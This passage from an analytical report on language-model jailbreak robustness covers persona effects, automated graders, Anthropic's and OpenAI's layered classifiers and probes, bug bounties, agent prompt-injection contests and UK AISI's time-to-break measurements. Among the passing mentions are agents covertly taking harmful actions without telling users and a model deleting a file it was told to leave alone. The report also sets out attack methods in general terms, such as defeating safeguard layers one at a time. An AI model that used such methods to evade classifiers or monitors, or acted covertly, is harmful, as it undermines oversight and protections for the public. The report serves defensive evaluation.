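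In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to break than the default did. This is about what chance would produce if the default were just one of six interchangeable states. It would then be the most vulnerable about one time in six, and some other state would be worse in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The result is still surprising because the researchers had prepared the attacks against the default, so it should have been the easiest state to break.

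To describe this instability, Park and colleagues propose a simple indicator:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the attack success rate across states)

A model whose attack success rate never changes has an SSI of 1. Under the attack that produced the rise from 2% to 58%, Llama 2 7B had success rates of 2, 14, 58, 16, 10 and 44% in the six states. The standard deviation is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives an SSI of 0.6. The same attack succeeds at similar rates against Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in the default state, 88% and 90%, but their SSIs are 0.88 and 0.62. The SSI measures only consistency, so a model can have a very high SSI even if attacks almost always succeed against it, as Vicuna 7B does at 0.977.

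No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. The one that raised Llama 2 7B's failures by 56 points under one attack raised them by 4 points under another and by none under the third. The wording of the personality description also mattered. On Llama 2 13B, the original description of an agreeable personality cut the attack success rate from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged about 18%. An operator therefore could not make a chatbot safer just by giving it a pleasant personality.

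The researchers also looked for an explanation inside Llama 2 13B. They found a direction in its internal activations that separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones. More attacks succeeded in the states where the model's activations lay further along this direction. As the researchers note, this is a correlation, and it does not show that the shift makes the attacks succeed.

All seven models are small and fairly old, and personality descriptions are a narrow sample of what operators write, so the results don't establish that a translator prompt would move GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate by 50 points. But the study does undermine treating one success rate as a property of the model. It also complicates the prediction from Wolf and colleagues' theory that a fixed instruction before the conversation makes an attack longer, because an instruction unrelated to safety can apparently make the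 attack easier.

### Graders and ageing test sets

With tens of thousands of answers to grade, another language model usually decides which ones are harmful. Xu and colleagues compared several automated graders with human labels on 300 examples. The best, a group of models that cross-checked one another, gave an attack success rate within 0.4 percentage points of the human figure. Llama Guard, a widely used single-model grader, was off by about 8 points, and a simple yes-or-no grader by almost 12. Graders tended to misclassify answers that opened in an obliging tone, whatever followed, and answers that contained harmful material within fiction. Errors of this size would not hide the difference between o1-mini and Mistral 7B, but they could easily reverse the order of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are 0.4 points apart.

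Grading errors also add up when a single failure counts against the model. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to fail at least once in a hundred attempts about 63% of the time. OpenAI raised this problem when reporting its GPT-5.6 results, noting that both the model and the grader have to be robust when the attack budget is large.

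Fixed prompts also have the weakness that developers can train on them once they are public, either deliberately or because the prompts turn up in web data. HarmBench was available before most of the stronger models in the comparison came out, so Xu and colleagues checked whether exposure to it could explain those models' scores. They wrote a new set of harmful requests that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench and ran the 13 attacks again. The newer models still did better than the older ones overall, but some individual results were much worse. Two attacks that had never worked on Qwen2.5-Max with the HarmBench requests succeeded on 74% and 66% of the new ones.

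They also trained two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, directly on HarmBench. The average attack success rate there fell from 60% to 32%, and on the new requests it fell by almost as much, 26 points. Exposure to a test set therefore inflates the score, but some of what the models learn also helps them resist other harmful requests. Even after this training, the older models did worse on HarmBench than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rates averaged about 20%. Exposure therefore probably doesn't fully explain the newer models' lead.

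This experiment changed the harmful requests but kept the attacks the same. It shows that refusals can carry over from one forbidden topic to another, but not that a model can resist a kind of attack its developer has never seen. A developer in 2025 could not have predicted from a high score on 13 known attacks how its model would respond to harmful requests written in verse. OpenAI's held-out attackers come closer to testing resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but the company still had to build them, and they can try only the strategies they have learned. People with other ideas and a reason to keep looking may find flaws that the fixed prompts and automated attackers miss.

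## Layered classifiers: how they work and how much they stop

Refusal training leaves gaps, so developers also put separate detectors around the model. Anthropic published one of the best-documented systems in January 2025 and has built on it since. In that version, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer while the model is still writing it (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

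### From written rules to a classifier

The developer starts by writing a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include high-school chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a category and retrain the classifiers.

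Training the classifiers takes many examples, and a language model writes most of them. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. It generates requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out any accidental refusals. Software then makes more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests so the classifiers learn what normal use looks like.

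The publisher from the earlier example could do the same for its detective novel. Its constitution would forbid naming the murderer but allow discussion of the setting and the reviews. A model would then write thousands of questions about the ending in English and Finnish, some disguised as requests for a retired inspector's memories of the case. This directly addresses mismatched generalization, but it covers only the languages and disguises that a person came up with or a model generated.

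The input classifier is a language model that reads and classifies the whole prompt. The output classifier's task is harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The system can't take back words it has already shown, so one high estimate should count even if later estimates are lower. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by scoring each point in the answer as

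score = (1 − ω) × (current estimate) + ω × (highest estimate so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. It starts at 0 because using the highest estimate from the beginning would train the classifier on only one token in each answer, which can make training unstable.

The classifier may still stop an answer too late. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, a user would already have seen harmful text in 117 cases (1.17% of attempts). In an early trial, an implementation error also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

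### The automated test

The fall in attack success from 86% to 4.4%, which Kumari reported, comes from Anthropic's test of an improved version of these classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used 10,000 prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic made the prompts by combining published jailbreak techniques, its own testers' discoveries and various ways of transforming text. It kept only those that got harmful help from the helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, so a random collection of jailbreaks from the internet would probably succeed less than 86% of the time.

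The grading set a low bar for a successful attack. An answer could count if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, including at least two harmful ones, so some of the answers in the remaining 4.4% may have been of little practical use. Sharma and colleagues also built a held-out set of 5,681 prompts using techniques absent from the data augmentation. They report the improvement for held-out attempts, so memorizing old attacks can't explain all of it.

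Other features of the test favoured the defender. Anthropic tuned the classifiers' thresholds on its own collection of jailbreaks, which may have made the result look slightly better than it would on unfamiliar ones. Some prompts were designed to evade classifiers, but none changed in response to what these classifiers blocked. The test is therefore much better evidence of how the classifiers handle known attacks than of how they would handle a patient attacker who can keep adjusting a new one.

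Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, based on 1,000 real conversations with an average input of 19,323 tokens and an average output of 607. The input classifier accounted for about 97% of the increase because both classifiers were built from the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the inputs were much longer than the outputs. A smaller classifier would have needed less computation, but when the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. Ball and colleagues' theorem concerns the same trade-off between computation and protection.

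### Reading both sides of the conversation

The 2025 design judged prompts and answers separately. Suppose a reader gives the publisher's chatbot a numbered list of characters and asks whom to suspect. The answer "number three" gives away the ending, but a classifier that reads only answers can't detect that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then monitors the answer in light of it. This made the system harder to break but required 50% more computation than the old pair.

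Putting a smaller classifier in front of the larger one reduces the cost. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes on only those it flags. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a closer check, not a refusal. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average exchange costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, as much as running the larger classifier on everything.

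The next change was to replace the smaller classifier with a linear probe of the guarded model's activations, which the system would otherwise discard. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. A high score means the exchange is probably harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

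The probe was difficult to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, and harmful exchanges often begin with innocent sentences. A probe that learned to flag those sentences would also flag innocent conversations that begin the same way. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave most of the weight in training to the highest-scoring passages. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe let about 1.4% succeed, close to the rate for a classifier that needs much more compute.

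In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Computation is relative to the original pair of classifiers.

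| Design | Computation | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The savings in computation are clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain because testers found so few flaws and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. If the final design had been as weak as the original pair, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and there was about a 12% chance they would have found one or none. Across the three newer designs, they found eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. This is fairly good evidence that reading both sides of the conversation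 helps, but it doesn't show which of the three designs is best.

No tester found a universal jailbreak in the final design. Experts outside the bounty programme found some in the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### The layers around GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for the GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, called a safety reasoner, classifies the answer by type of threat, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

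The two larger models, Sol and Terra, also have activation classifiers for the most sensitive uses. These detect patterns in the model's activations which suggest it may be about to produce harmful content. When they find one, the system pauses the output and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm may cause only a short delay for the user. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ.

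Other automated systems scan across conversations for behaviour that no single message would reveal, such as repeated attempts to get practical help with dangerous biology. OpenAI can send accounts that reach a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and can then restrict what the user can do or ban the account. The company says it is less worried about one answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need help over many steps, with a risk of refusal or a ban at each.

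Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 depends heavily on its outer layers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released it on 9 June, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

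When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic described as its next most capable model. The switch happens in under 5% of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

Having Opus 4.8 answer flagged requests makes false alarms less annoying, since a biology student whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model. It also means that an attacker whose request is flagged gets only what Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway. Anthropic tells users when it has blocked a request. Honest users ought to know which model they are talking to, but the drawback is that attackers also learn that their last attempt failed.

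Fable 5 also has access controls and refusal training, and Anthropic runs offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they have taken place. For this monitoring, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. CMOtech UK reported that the data helps Anthropic detect new jailbreaks and harmful projects spread over several requests. Anthropic has said that it won't train new models on the data. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that the policy has real drawbacks with customers.

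Offline monitoring can't prevent the first harmful answer, but it can shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working and help the developer train a better classifier, as Anthropic did after the bypass that led to the June export controls. The company says it aims to make every jailbreak either narrow or very hard to find, and to quickly shut down those that succeed. This strategy is plausible against a long cyber-attack, but weaker if a single conversation can give an attacker everything he needs.

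### How often layers fail together

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if the same inputs fool both. For cases in between,

joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each layer and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 0.1, a correlation of only 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 3.7%, almost four times the rate for independent layers.

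Even independent layers protect less if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. If each of two layers misses one attack in ten, someone trying random attacks against both at once would need about 100 tries on average. An attacker who could see which layer had stopped each attempt, and could keep what worked against the first while working on the second, might need about ten tries for each, or 20 in all. In 2025 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, reported that attacking the layers of a safeguard pipeline one at a time can defeat the whole pipeline.

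There is surprisingly little published evidence on how correlated real layers are. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from paid attackers and added Anthropic's safeguards one by one. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. (The first figure is low probably because the attackers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers no longer addressed the original ones.)

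The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other layers. To tell whether its errors are correlated with theirs, we need to know what share of attacks it stops when working alone. If that share is also about 75%, the errors look independent, but if it is 99%, attacks that get past the other layers are also much more likely than most to get past the output classifier.

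Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to the same recorded attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external ones. This is probably because the probe uses the guarded model's activations, while the external classifiers use the text.

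The probe and the external classifiers are less correlated, but they are not independent. Both were trained on the same synthetic conversations, and another Anthropic classifier labeled the probe's training data. If the constitution leaves out a dangerous topic, both may miss it. The recorded attacks also came from people who were not trying to beat this particular combination, whereas a real attacker would look for inputs that fool both.

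OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, but it doesn't show how much their errors overlap. OpenAI's figures for its two-tier monitor suggest that overlap can be large, at least when one monitor checks both the prompt and the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity cases, the monitor caught 74.9% of dangerous prompts, 79.8% of dangerous answers and 80.6% overall.

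If "overall" means that the monitor flagged either the prompt or the answer, and all three figures cover the same cases, independent errors would have produced a joint miss rate of about 5% in cybersecurity. The actual rate was 19.4%. In biology, the corresponding figures would be about 1.3% and 5.2%. On this reading, checking the prompt as well as the answer caught almost nothing extra in cybersecurity. Two checks by the same monitor should have more similar errors than a refusal and a probe, so the overlap between other layers is probably smaller. The result is still a good reason not to multiply layers' miss rates without measuring how often they miss the same cases.

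### What layers change in the adversarial premise

Layered classifiers can make a system much harder to misuse even if the underlying model remains as easy to fool. In Anthropic's automated test, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate without any change to Claude. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its filters, resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is harmless, so that increase is not a direct measure of robustness. Still, assessing how dangerous a product is requires testing it with its safeguards in place, because a successful attack on the model alone may not work on the whole system.

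Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two of the attacks that had evaded the 2025 classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker with no expertise would have trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones. But one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, and a better attack might reduce it very little.

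Partial protection matters more when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume, from the results of their best paid attacker, that 60% of the answers he gets past the classifiers are detailed and 40% are half as detailed. His chance of completing a step is then

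0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, a novice's chance of finishing falls from about 8% without safeguards to about two in a million with them. Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since real novices can ask again after a mistake and some steps are much harder than others. A universal jailbreak that preserved the model's abilities would bring the chance of completing each step back to 95% and remove the protection, which is why developers care much more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

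Classifiers therefore bear mainly on the second claim of the adversarial premise, that attackers have the resources to search for the flaws and find them. They don't refute the first. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite its layered safeguards. Classifiers also don't meet Yudkowsky's standard of one main line of defence that is meant to hold by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI are betting instead that several imperfect layers will make the search take more resources than most attackers have, and how good a bet this is depends on how much the search requires.

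The classifiers are less relevant to the third claim, about a model's own optimization. A classifier trained to recognise questions about chemical weapons would not be expected to react if a model deleted a file it was supposed to leave alone during an ordinary programming job. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could write new constitutions for misaligned models, but the ones they tested were about weapons.

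## Bug bounties and public contests

People who hope to be paid for a jailbreak can try something else when a classifier blocks them, unlike a fixed set of test prompts. In 2024 Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it let anyone attack a newer version, and one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

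### The 2024 bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, free time and ethical judgment. The invitees included professors, contractors who test models for a living, and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

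Participants had two months to find one technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. An answer passed if its score on a list of expected details was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic described the system's design to participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

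Participants sent in 113 reports, and none had answers to all ten questions. Nine reports had answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report had answers to more than five, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading with long or loosely related answers that weren't very useful. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

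The headline figure of 3,000 hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs and a survey of participants, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this estimate may be too high because participants reported their own hours.

The prototype was also too strict for commercial use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic did not count one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, because it traced the result to the implementation error that let users keep reading a flagged answer. That is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

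### The public challenge

The challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's summary, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got past all eight questions, but four participants, some possibly working in teams, did so on the last two days.

Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It called another a borderline case, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and substantially change the prompt for some other questions. The remaining two also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. All four results would have been equally useful to someone who wanted the information. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000, including extra prizes it added afterwards.

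The challenge differed from the bounty in that it tested a newer system focused on chemical weapons. The bounty tested a prototype that covered four kinds of weapon and refused many harmless requests. Participants in the challenge could also have an automated grader check each answer, whereas a real attacker could check an answer only by following the instructions and seeing whether they worked. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have investigated persistent attackers and retrained the classifiers against their methods.

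The figure of 339 covers only people who got past at least one question. In total, 13,960 users tried the system, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The filter reasonably excludes casual visitors, but it also excludes serious attackers who failed every question. The contest therefore produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours if only the 339 are counted, or in an estimated 10,000 hours or more if all users are.

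### How much a failed search shows

Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a search that finds nothing gives a 95% upper limit of

λ = 3/T

For 3,000 hours of effort, the upper limit on the discovery rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, participants would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. For the central estimate of 4,720 hours, the limit is about one per 1,600 hours.

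The true rate could be far below this upper limit, or even zero. But a rate of one per 1,000 hours would not be very reassuring, because 25 people working full time would put in that many hours in a week. The limit is also consistent with the result of the public challenge. If the prototype had yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty would still have produced none about 44% of the time. The two results alone therefore don't show that the prototype was harder to break.

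FAR.AI tested four leading models and found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says the cost of finding one is therefore above $14,200. The search had cost that much without success, but the average cost of a success could be lower. Assuming a constant success rate per dollar, the same arithmetic gives a 95% lower limit on that average of about a third as much, or $4,700.

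One good reason to doubt that the rate is constant is that attackers learn. All four successful participants in the public challenge finished in the last two of its seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. The prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also explain the timing, by attracting more effort. But if the rate rises with practice, a search that stops early will make the system look safer than it is. The opposite could happen if people try their best ideas first and then run out.

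Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose that only a tenth of the 3,000 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak. Only 300 hours would then be relevant, and the upper limit on the rate at which those people find universal jailbreaks would be one per 100 hours. Anthropic can't know the right fraction in advance or work it out from the total number of hours.

### Later bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

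In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only bounty on an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. Later rounds tested the newer designs, and the maximum reward rose to $35,000. The table compares the results of these later rounds, most of which come from Cunningham and colleagues, with the earlier ones. To count as universal in the bounties, a jailbreak had to make the guarded model answer every test question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

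| System tested | Recorded effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 prototype | Over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 attempts | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 attempts | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 attempts | 0 |
| Probe and external classifier | 198,000 attempts, 1,736 hours | 0 |
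| Claude Fable 5, before launch | Over 1,000 hours | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in the system with separate classifiers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one in the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times help show what a successful attacker needs, but they leave out everyone who tried and failed. In the round on the probe design, participants made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, 695,000 attempts would have taken about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 hours for each of the four jailbreaks. Both the 27-hour and 1,500-hour figures could come from the same bounty, but a developer who quotes only the second makes the system sound safer.

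The counts of universal jailbreaks, like those of high-risk flaws, are too small to rank the designs. Even if the probe design had the same rate of universal jailbreaks as the separate classifiers, its round would have had a 32% chance of finding none.

Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage design without finding a universal jailbreak, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks in the same system. This is a more direct warning, because it shows that the bounty measured only what its participants could do.

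Anthropic also reported that bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours before its launch. By the same calculation, this rules out only rates of discovery above about one per 330 hours, a looser limit than the 2024 bounty gave. The result also doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks, such as the one that led to export controls three days after the launch.

### Contests on AI agents

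The largest contests have tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools to take actions such as sending emails or buying goods. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in March and April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's 44 simulated jobs, performed by agents built on 22 models. In one, the agent worked as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records but was allowed to discuss only the current user's. Participants tried to make the agents break such rules by talking to them or by prompt injection.

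Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a prize pool of $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke the rules in every kind of task it was given. Zou and colleagues also report a 12.7% success rate per user session, which can contain several attempts. Per session, direct conversation succeeded 5.7% of the time and prompt injection 27.1%.

An automated system judged the entries first, and experts from the British and American government institutes handled appeals. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and reran them on 19 models, including some not in the contest. Most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 tries.

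The contest is strong evidence that agents under attack don't reliably follow rules that may appear only in the instructions for one job, such as a rule about whose medical records a clerk may discuss. It is much weaker evidence about the requests developers try hardest to block, such as requests for help making weapons, which a developer can train a model for years to refuse.

Zou and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's robustness and its capability, as measured by scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to break.

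*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up contest in late 2025, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final message to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had a correlation of −0.31 with GPQA scores, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

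With only 13 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with capability helping a lot, making no difference, or hurting somewhat. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. But they succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though the two models had almost the same GPQA score. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than raw capability. This fits Alexander's doubt in 2022 that greater intelligence would fix the problem. It also suggests that developers can make models more robust, since attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the least robust model as against the most robust.

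In the follow-up, the number of successful attacks on every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of flaws. But these totals include people reusing an attack that had already worked, and for several models they rose sharply when somebody apparently found an effective one. A constant rate of successes therefore doesn't imply the constant rate of new discoveries that the calculation for universal jailbreaks requires.

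Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. Those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A person who breaks the strongest model may therefore get usable attacks on its competitors without further work.

The organizers had the vendors' classifiers and filters switched off, so these rates are for models without those outer safeguards. They also showed attackers the earlier conversation and told them exactly which action to cause, although a real attacker would usually have to guess. Gray Swan has run further rounds in 2026, the latest in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection also co-sponsored a three-week public bounty, still under way when the company described it, on prompt injection against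 agents in their production software, which is closer to what a real attacker would face.

### Who takes part and for what reward

A few people can determine the result of a contest. In the follow-up, Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The most successful group of attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and one person wrote every attack in it. Without that person's entries, the models might have looked noticeably safer, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how thorough a search was.

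Bounties attract people who are willing to report what they find. A criminal with a working jailbreak may prefer to use it, and an intelligence service has no reason to sell one for $15,000. The 2024 bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, and most participants must have earned nothing. An experienced security tester could probably find better-paid work. But participants also had advantages over real attackers, since they got feedback and did not have to hide.

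Rewards also influence what people look for. In the 2024 bounty, an answer earned its full reward if it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so nobody had a financial reason to improve it further. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail, and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The change encouraged people to look for universal jailbreaks, but gave them less reason to report partial ones. Gray Swan's first contest rewarded speed and the number of successes, among other things, which favours people who can find many easy flaws quickly.

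Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons. For attacks that hijack an agent, the public programme requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time, whereas Gray Swan's follow-up contest required only one success. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of winning attacks, some failed even against the model they had originally beaten.

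### Who decides what counts

Anthropic's standing bounty, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic alone decides whether the answers reveal enough. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. There are good reasons to keep such material private, but Anthropic benefits from a finding of "no universal jailbreak" and also writes the definition, grades the entries and controls what participants can say about them.

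Anthropic's grading of claimed jailbreaks can be right. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported how the company responded to one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, which is plausible because a weaker model answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. It said the rest contained only general information that was already public. A contest that counted every answer that looked forbidden would have recorded a successful jailbreak.

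0DIN, a separate bounty programme for AI models, runs attacks that have worked before and counts those that still do. It has a commercial interest in finding many. In *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, published while Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, 0DIN claimed that it already had 11 jailbreaks before the one that led to the suspension. That count and Anthropic's count of zero universal jailbreaks could both be correct, because 0DIN counts differently. To compare them, an outsider would need to know how many prohibited questions each of the 11 got answered, in how much detail, and whether Fable 5 or its weaker substitute wrote the answers.

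## Independent testers: the hours and dollars needed to break deployed models

UK AISI and FAR.AI don't sell the models they test. UK AISI has measured the effort needed to break them in hours of work by its experts, and FAR.AI has measured it in dollars.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. By then the institute had studied more than 30 leading models and had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked. These jailbreaks reliably produced prohibited information that was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

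The rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours that Davies described comes from these tests. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. An expert broke the older model by finding and applying an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer model, released six months later, required a new attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. It links the improvement to better safety training, real-time monitoring and developers' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

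The 40-fold increase therefore compares the time needed to look up an attack with the time needed to invent one. Breaking the older model might also have taken hours if nobody had published an attack on it. And if somebody published the seven-hour attack, others might break the newer model in ten minutes until its developer fixed the flaw. The increase is still good news, because many more people can copy an attack than can invent one.

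Davies reports that getting one model to comply with biological requests took about five hours, compared with about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also reports that, among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

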